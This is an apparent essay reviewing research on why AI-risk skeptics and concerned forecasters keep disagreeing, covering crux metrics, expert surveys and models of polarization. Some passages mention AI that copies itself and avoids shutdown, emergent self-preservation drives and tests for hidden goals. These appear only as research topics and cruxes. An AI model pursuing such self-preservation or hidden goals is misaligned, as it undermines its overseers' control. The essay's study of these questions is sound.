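The concerned group's median, at first 250 times the skeptics', was still about 170 times as high after two months of argument.

Much of the small movement also had other causes. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because the release of GPT-4 that spring had made governments and the public take the risk more seriously. One moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people might survive. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

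### How well the sides understood each other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed the same points when they summarized the skeptics' case. The skeptics also correctly reported that their opponents thought alignment was technically difficult, that AI was progressing fast, and that companies had incentives to be careless.

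One skeptic, under the alias Blake, even imitated an opponent's irritation. Writing the concerned side's case, Blake complained that the skeptics, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding," had given no convincing reason to stop worrying about instrumental convergence.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission could matter, because believing that any one failure is enough to prevent survival leads to much higher estimates of the risk. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making this point, so the skeptics may have missed a minority view.

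The researchers judged the summaries by comparing the lists and did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants volunteered that they felt misunderstood. A harder test would have been to mix the skeptics' summaries with genuine ones and see whether concerned participants could tell them apart. Rosenberg and colleagues claim only moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause, which seems right because people can list an argument correctly without seeing why it convinces anyone. Still, a misunderstanding large enough to produce a 170-fold gap should have been easier to find.

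### Two measures of a crux

The institute wanted to know which events before 2030 would most change people's minds. Its first measure, value of information, estimates how much one person can expect to learn from finding out whether an event happens. It depends on how likely each outcome is and how far each would move the person's estimate. The second, value of discrimination, estimates how much closer together or further apart two people can expect their estimates to be after they both find out.

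Suppose, with invented figures, that a skeptic and a concerned person consider the same possible event:

| | Chance that the event happens | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | about 0.12% |
| Concerned person | 50% | 26% | 14% | 20% |

The last column follows from the others. The skeptic's current estimate, for example, is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.02%, or about 0.12%.

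To calculate value of information, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use entropy:

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest when they are at 50%. If p is the person's present estimate, q is the chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates they would hold if it did or didn't, then

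value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

Learning whether the catastrophe will occur would remove all uncertainty, so the maximum possible value is H(p). The event in the table is worth about 20% of that maximum to the skeptic and about 2% to the concerned person. But the concerned person learns about six times as much in absolute terms, because the skeptic was nearly certain to begin with. The institute therefore reports both the percentage and the absolute value.

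The gap between the two people is now about 20 percentage points. If the event happens, both become more worried and the gap widens to 25 points. If it doesn't, both become less worried and the gap narrows to 14. The institute combines the two people's probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The skeptic's odds are 1 to 9 and the concerned person's are 1 to 1, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 14, or just under 17 points. Because this is smaller than the current gap, the event counts as a "convergent" crux, even though the two would be further apart if it happened.

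Measuring the gap as a ratio reverses the result. The concerned person's estimate is now about 170 times the skeptic's. That ratio would fall to 26 if the event happened and rise to 700 if it didn't. The institute's scale for disagreement reflects both differences and ratios to some extent. It measures how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's estimate and the other was right. On that scale, the invented event would remove about 13% of the disagreement.

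### Different cruxes for different sides

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four questions. These are the median answers for some of the events that mattered most to one group or the other. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

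| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: catastrophe if it does | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
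| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause human extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

Apart from the questions about what their own peers would think, the two groups' top five cruxes did not overlap. The concerned participants wanted to know whether alignment was solvable. A theoretical solution would cut their median estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the median skeptic's estimate. Many skeptics thought extinction unlikely because people are hard to kill, so they cared more about lethal technology and about AI systems that tried to seize power. The explanation based on different models predicts this pattern.

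Rosenberg and colleagues found no question whose answer would almost entirely resolve the two groups' disagreement. They illustrate such a question with two imaginary people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, so they disagree only about whether the growth will come. They would almost entirely agree by 2030, once they knew whether it had.

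The best convergent crux was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other question due to be resolved by 2030.

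For the median pair, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the effect was small. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and would move only to 0.22% if it happened. Yael gave it 31.5% and would move to 30.5% if it happened, widening the gap from about 23 points to 30, or to 19.4% if it didn't, narrowing the gap to 19. On the institute's scale, the pair could expect to lose about 5% of their disagreement, mostly because Yael would be reassured if the finding didn't happen.

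Some popular topics turned out to be very weak cruxes. The median person in both groups would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from whether the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or from whether the government required companies to test AI before release. Many participants didn't think 4% growth would be surprising, or didn't see how it related to the risk.

Events before 2030 might explain so little for several reasons. A few years can reveal only part of what matters by 2100. The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or higher. People may also imagine different versions of the same event. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture one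 that only technically fits the wording.

The participants did not forecast what they would believe if several of the events happened, so we can't tell from the study how much closer a run of surprises would bring the groups. They may also have missed better questions. Good cruxes are hard to find on other subjects too. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and measured how much the market price moved when each crux resolved. The best models they tested, which date from early 2026, did only slightly better than a baseline of moments chosen at random.

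### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question was about other superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five alignment researchers: Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Rohin Shah.

Each group gave much less weight to the other's authorities than to its own. If the median superforecaster came to put AI extinction at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. But of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimates at all if three of the five researchers halved theirs. One of them, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently, and wasn't sure that their changing their minds later should count for much if they couldn't convince Gus now.

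The question about alignment researchers was the most likely to push the groups further apart. The median pair for this question were Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, who put it at one in a billion. Riley's estimate would drop to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire's would stay the same. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that they would change their minds, so Riley's estimate would still be 30% on average. Claire thought the chance was only 1%. If Claire was right, Riley would probably become more worried and the gap would grow.

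People who blame group loyalty could point to this as their best evidence. But someone with no group loyalty could also reasonably pay attention to trusted peers. If several careful people who had worried about AI for years suddenly became much less worried, they would probably have learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is the more likely explanation, though they say their study can't distinguish it from simple deference.

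The study also compared future events with one another, rather than the effect of a peer's opinion with that of an argument. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some participants new evidence, and others the same evidence along with the news that it had changed their peers' minds. If both groups changed their views equally, peers' opinions would matter mainly as a sign that evidence existed. If only the second group changed its views, that would suggest deference, although the peers might have understood the evidence better.

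### A wider outcome and a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a cluster of bad outcomes from AI before the year 3023. It included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, but they expected the harm at different times:

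| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.

This gives some support to the explanation based on definitions. Many members of the group that said 0.12% did not consider AI safe, though a reader who knew only that figure and the other group's 20% might think they did. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and Blake objected to the idea that only the other group was concerned about risk. Another participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance.

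But the two groups still disagree about the narrow question as much as before. The skeptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30% because the new, broader question included outcomes they considered fairly likely. When the survey asked about AI deliberately causing human extinction before 2100, the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. Someone who must decide whether to halt AI development this decade also needs an answer to the narrower question.

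The two groups in the survey gave almost identical probabilities, 88% and 90%, that AI better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never." Some participants added that such a change would not necessarily be bad.

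Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay:

- The last few percent of tasks could keep humans necessary for a long time, as they have with self-driving cars.
- AI might be slow to develop the physical abilities it would need to control resources.
- People might develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or because they decided against it. The median skeptic gave this about a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

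### Habits of thought, and who was missing

The researchers traced some of these differences to views that go beyond AI. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only when the subject was AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another thought their position forced them to argue this way, because someone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen and can't just point to history, as someone who predicts continuity can. Someone replied that this was true but didn't help the concerned side, since most long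 arguments about the future have been wrong. The institute would like to run the same comparison on other controversies, which would show whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general.

The study's main limitation is that it did not test disagreement among rationalists, since nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. Judging by their public estimates, Yudkowsky and Christiano would probably both have been in the concerned group. The study is therefore better evidence of why the community fails to persuade careful outsiders than of why its own members disagree. Many of the rankings of individual cruxes are also unreliable because the study had only 22 participants.

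The concerned group's answers offer some hints about disputes within the community. By the end, its members' estimates still ranged from 2.4% to 55%. They also disagreed about whether explosive economic growth by 2070, meaning more than 15% in a single year, would be a bad sign. Five thought it would make catastrophe more likely, and six thought it would make it less likely, for example because it would show that people could control very powerful AI. Even on the METR question, two members who knew the same arguments reacted in opposite ways. Xander thought evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise the risk, because it would mean that less time was left. Zoe would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to discover it by 2030.

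### Scientists and a lecture audience

Adversarial collaborations commonly end without anyone switching sides, even when opponents can run experiments to test their claims. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One participant said that people rarely change their minds but become slightly more open-minded.

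None of the 29 respondents said that the results had favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. This could be motivated reasoning, or scholars whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer the survey. In many of the projects, each theory also held under different conditions, so there was no clear loser. All 29 had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey probably missed the worst experiences. Even so, 27 said they would do it again, and nobody thought the research was worse than their other work.

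The share of people who change their minds is a poor measure of whether opponents converge. In the 2023 study of AI risk, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, while only a third of the scholars clearly reported a change. But the gap in the AI study remained, because the skeptics moved in both directions and the concerned group moved only a short way. Unlike people arguing about superintelligence, the scholars could also collect new data on the question that divided them.

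An ordinary audience changed its views much faster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026, where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies continued largely unimpeded.

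Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys in a way the researchers could match. Their median answer rose from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

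| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This fits Soares's experience that argument can persuade listeners even when it fails with a committed opponent. It also suggests that poor communication matters more for newcomers, who may be missing steps in the argument that an hour's discussion can supply. However, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They answered the second survey right after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody measured whether the change lasted.

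The expert group is too small to show much, since its 20% represents only two people. Its members also weren't clearly opponents of Soares, because estimates before the event did not differ significantly with familiarity. Their failure to shift is therefore weak evidence about whether he could have persuaded a skeptic.

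## How splits of this kind are studied

The Forecasting Research Institute followed 22 people for two months. Other researchers have surveyed larger groups, analyzed recorded arguments, simulated communities on a computer, or compared the AI dispute with older ones in science and religion. Few of them studied rationalists specifically, but their results are relevant to all four explanations of why the disagreement lasts.

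### Surveys of experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major conference in the field. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements about AI risk and their knowledge of eight technical terms.

Field found two clusters of opinion, and calls them the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The pattern fits the explanation based on world models, because beliefs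 about how AI works go together with beliefs about how dangerous it is.

But the clusters are groups of statements, and people may not divide as neatly. Field linked two statements when the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Respondents spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried would produce the same links. On seven of the nine statements, the average answer was within half a point of the middle of a five-point scale. 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

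The clearest division was between safety researchers and everyone else. These are average ratings, where 5 means strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
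| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

All the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers of sevenths, so they probably come from only seven people.

Field's most quoted result is about instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paper-clip example. 21% of respondents said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low. Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise very capable AIs, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises, which would make it a failure of communication.

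People's views on AI risk could easily affect how much they know about it, rather than the reverse. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds the danger far-fetched will soon stop reading. A job can also link worry and familiarity. Most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship, and presumably they took up the work because they were worried and learned the terms by doing it. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. If the seven safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, which is a guess, they alone could account for more than half of that correlation.

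The survey also included a small experiment to test whether familiarity with AI safety arguments causes concern. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that familiarity causes concern, but it could have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each passage had about 20 readers, and reading an excerpt for five minutes gives someone little familiarity with the literature. A better experiment would give a random half of the volunteers a full course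 on AI safety and question everyone again a year later.

People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the name for the argument. And unfamiliarity can't explain disputes inside the rationalist community, where both Yudkowsky and Christiano have used the concept for years.

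Surveys usually report one median per group, which hides how much the members disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The spread within each group was far larger. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread almost evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Knowing a person's group would not have helped much in guessing their answer.

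Ratios can make such differences look more important than they are. One in a trillion and one in a million differ by a factor of a million, but few people would act differently on them. Some of the spread may also come from how people handle small numbers. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. The change of format gave respondents no new information about extinction, so a survey that uses only one format can't show how firmly people hold their estimates.

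### Taking recorded arguments apart

Surveys record what people believe but little of their reasoning. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for that reasoning in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, where guests often talk for two or three hours. They first posted the study in December 2025, and the revised version covers 491 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

No person could compare that many arguments by hand, so they had language models do it in four steps:

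1. Summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. Break each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, and label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgment. The models also fill in premises that the guest needed but never stated.
3. Pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different guest, and decide whether one person could consistently hold both.
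4. If not, find the premises that conflict, and separate the root conflicts from those that would disappear once the roots were settled.

At each step, two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final choice.

One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. LeCun argued that everyone's AI assistant will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that new technologies have always produced countermeasures. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require extremely complex software that never has a bug, and that humanity would get no second chance if it did. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable. The models' analysis contained three root conflicts: whether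 AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to unrecoverable disasters.

Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which gave 7,526 conflicting pairs. They then compared what the two sides disagreed about with what they talked about:

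| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so of root conflicts. Although the guests talked mostly about facts, most of their disagreements were about causes and predictions. On this evidence, people want much the same things whether or not they expect catastrophe, as the Forecasting Research Institute's project also suggested.

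The method can find disputes over values in transcripts, even if people seldom state them. The models inferred unstated values, which made up 42.5% of all the value judgments in the data. The study's comparison with another subject is stronger evidence. When guests argued about AI companions, value judgments made up about a third of the conflicts, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine is worth having. However, there were too few of these arguments to rule out chance as the reason that values stood out.

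The last part of the study groups the causal arguments on each side. The most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning. Another common one was that AI would outpace human oversight. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, since it is designed rather than evolved. Koçak and colleagues summarize the difference as design versus emergence. Optimists see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Barnett and colleagues' dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares over natural selection is about the same difference.

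That summary is partly the researchers' interpretation, since they matched the two sides' arguments by hand. It also makes each side look more united than it was. The models found 32 causal mechanisms among the pessimists and 38 among the optimists, so even the most common one on each side supported only a small part of that side's case.

The pessimists' arguments were also slightly longer. Across all the topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's study seemed to differ greatly in how far they trusted arguments with many steps, but any such difference hardly shows in how the two sides talk on a podcast.

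Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. But they checked only the extraction of the chains, and the main result depends on later judgments about which premises conflict. One host also chose all the guests, who were speaking to a large audience. People who reached their conclusions through loyalty or motivated reasoning would still defend them in public with claims about causes. Koçak and colleagues accept this and make no claim about why their speakers hold their views. The method would also miss cases where two guests used the same word for different disasters without explaining it, so we can learn little about p(doom) estimates from the low figure for definitions.

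### A simulated community that splits

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) asked whether a community can split permanently even if all its members are honest, want the truth and see the same evidence. Their motivating example was the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, so they prescribe antibiotics for months. Most think these patients have something else. Both groups want to help and read the same studies, but each discounts the other's results.

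In their simulation, a group of agents chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the agents who think B is probably better try it several times and report the results truthfully to everyone. The others use A, which produces no new information. Then all the agents update their credence that B is better.

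The agents give less weight to a report when its author's credence is far from their own. In the simpler version of the model, an agent first works out the credence that full trust in the report would justify, and then moves only part of the way there. The fraction is

weight = 1 − m × d,

where d is the difference between the two credences and m is the level of distrust. The weight can't go below zero. If m is 2, agents completely ignore anyone whose credence is 50 or more percentage points from theirs.

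In this example round, m is 2 and B works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ines starts out giving B a 60% chance of being better, Joel 30% and Kira 20%. Ines tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, a result about five times as likely if B is better. The figures for Ines and Joel match an example of O'Connor and Weatherall's, and Kira is an invented addition.

| | Credence before | Weight given to Ines's result | Credence after | Credence after, with full trust |
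|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Joel | 30% | 40% | 45% | 68% |
| Kira | 20% | 20% | 27% | 56% |

All three moved toward the truth, but Ines moved fastest. She and Kira are now 61 points apart, so Kira will ignore everything Ines reports. Kira isn't trying B herself either, so if they were the only two agents, they would disagree forever.

Joel can prevent this. He still gives Ines's reports a weight of 14%, so another seven successes would lift him just past 50%, and he would start trying B himself. Kira would listen to Joel because his belief is only 23 points from hers. If he then got seven successes out of ten, she would move from 27% to 48%. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a similar remedy for the Lyme dispute, a review of the evidence by neutral researchers whom both sides still trust.

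They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of many settings. When agents trusted everyone equally, they always reached a consensus, usually the right one. Across all the settings, half of the runs ended in a lasting split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. These percentages depend on which settings were chosen, and a run counted as split even if only one agent held out. When distrust was too weak for any agent to ignore another completely, the community always agreed eventually but took two or three times as long as with full trust. An observer partway through a run could not have told a permanent split from a slow consensus, and neither can anyone looking at the AI dispute after less than twenty years.

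In a follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), the agents hold beliefs about several separate questions and distrust those whose overall beliefs differ from their own. They tend to form factions that agree on every question, even though the questions are unrelated. The beliefs about AI in Field's clusters may go together because they follow from one world model or, as with these agents, because people learned them from the same trusted sources.

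Distrust is always a mistake in these models because every agent reports honestly and competently, but in real life it can protect people. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the research committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954, which spread misleading results about smoking. They also mention other simulations in which a community does better if its members can ignore a biased source. They don't claim that their agents are fully rational. For example, suppose Joel, still at 30%, hears from two colleagues who are both at 60%. One reports seven successes out of ten, and the other reports three. The reports cancel out, so a Bayesian who trusted both would stay at 30%. Under the model's rule, Joel ends at 23% if he hears about the seven successes first and at 29% if he hears about the three first, because the first report changes how much he trusts the second.

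The simulation shows that lasting camps can form without bias, dishonesty or unequal access to evidence, but it can't show that the AI camps formed this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, most of the skeptics said they would not change their views at all if well-known alignment researchers changed theirs, which resembles behavior in the simulation. But nobody can run repeated trials of superintelligence, so people in the AI dispute discount one another's judgment much more often than one another's data. An experiment could measure distrust of data by showing people the same safety test and telling some of them that MIRI ran it and others that an AI company did.

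### When scientists can't agree on what counts as a test

Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his detectors were picking up gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, but far stronger than most physicists thought possible. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the people involved and described a circular problem he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a working detector to find out whether waves that strong exist, but they can't tell whether a detector works unless they know whether it should be finding them.

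Weber's critics tried to break the circle by feeding artificial pulses into the detectors. Weber's method of analysis was worse than theirs at finding these pulses, but he could reply that real waves might look different. Collins concluded that experiments alone had not settled the matter, and that physicists also had to decide whose work to trust. The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, arguing that the critics had won on good evidence, including plain errors in Weber's work. In one case Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings turned out to be about four hours apart. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and the waves were much too weak for Weber's equipment to detect.

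Testing AI safety can be circular in a similar way. To trust a test for hidden goals, researchers need to know that it finds them in systems that have them, but they can't be sure which systems do. They can check the test by planting hidden goals, much like feeding pulses into a detector, but a pessimist can object that a goal that arises by itself during training may look different. Karnofsky and Soares ran into a similar problem when they realized that each would use his own views to judge which alignment papers showed real progress. Franklin's account is the more hopeful one for AI, because it suggests that opponents can sometimes find a mistake that even the losing side's sympathizers acknowledge.

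Collins used the term "core set" for the few scientists who do the disputed experiments or theory and whose opinions decide the outcome. Physicists knew who belonged to Weber's core set, because anyone could see who had built a detector. In the AI dispute, people also disagree about who the experts are. Field surveyed mostly authors of machine learning papers, but many rationalists would rather trust people who have spent years thinking about superintelligence. Collins also noticed that people further from the core set tend to be more certain, because they don't see how messy the work is. Yudkowsky is an exception, since he has been at the center of the argument from the start and is one of the most certain people in it.

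Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the best-known account of how scientists can stay divided without anyone being foolish. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a model achievement from which scientists learn which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Scientists with rival paradigms often talk past each other because each side judges the other by its own standards. In a later essay, Kuhn added that scientists share some general values, such as accuracy, simplicity and wide scope, but weigh them differently. Field draws on a similar distinction by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between an "engineering" approach of starting from the failures of existing systems and a "philosophy" approach of reasoning about what very advanced systems would be like.

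The comparison probably gives both approaches too much credit. The rival paradigms Kuhn described had real achievements, and nobody has aligned a superintelligence. The AI dispute looks more like the stage Kuhn described before a field has its first paradigm, when several schools compete, each rebuilds the subject from its foundations, and their members write books for anyone who is interested. Researchers who share a paradigm mostly write short papers for one another. Much of the argument over AI has taken place in long essays that start from first principles and in a popular book.

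Kuhn also quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. David Hull and two colleagues tested this on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after 1859 and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Age may therefore entrench views less than the anecdotes suggest, though Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano have now argued about AI for much of their careers.

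### Schisms in religion and politics

Scientists can disagree for decades and stay in the same profession, but churches and political parties more often break apart, and researchers have asked what turns a disagreement into a split. The social psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher studied the Italian Communist Party, which split in 1991 when it gave up its name, and the Church of England's conflict over the ordination of women. In both cases, members who wanted to leave thought the change had destroyed what the group stood for, while those who accepted it thought it expressed the group's real values. Members who felt that nobody would listen to them were more willing to leave. The sociologists John Sutton and Mark Chaves compared American Protestant denominations from 1890 to 1990, including many that never split. They linked schisms to leaders' attempts to centralize control and found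 that conflict over doctrine was not enough to explain them.

This research fits the disputes of 2026 quite well. Bensinger and Ngo think that helping to found AI companies betrayed the AI safety movement's purpose, while people who joined those companies see it as serving that purpose. Habryka has complained that a funder punished people for speaking openly and has thought about quitting, which resembles what Sani and Reicher found among members who felt unheard.

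*Schism Begets Schism*, a 2019 LessWrong essay, argues that once one group leaves, others soon follow. It cites Luther, who didn't want to found a church, and the more than 40 Lutheran denominations that now exist in North America alone. It also argues that LessWrong suffered when many of its writers left for their own blogs. Readers replied that most of these separations were friendly, that MIRI and CFAR separated to specialize, and that reading several blogs is easier than belonging to two churches. One reader pointed out that effective altruism had held together for about ten years despite its very different causes, perhaps because members hoped for money from Open Philanthropy. The essay picks examples that suit its thesis, so it is better evidence of what members feared than of how movements behave.

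In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay in The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares the AI debate to a religious schism between two sects. One worships technological progress, and its creed is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that uses the words "we believe" 113 times. The other is the rationalists, whose debates remind Farrell of medieval philosophers disputing the nature of angels. He traces both sects to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within about thirty years. He thinks the feud makes both sides say foolish things and leaves little attention for practical questions.

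Farrell is right that the two groups inherited many of the same ideas, and the comparison captures the tone of the fight on social media, but it explains less about the disagreement itself. Likening a belief to religion doesn't show that it is false, and Vinge's prediction looks much less eccentric in 2026 than it did when Farrell mocked it. Farrell also places the split between rationalists and their enemies, so his comparison can't explain why rationalists disagree with one another.

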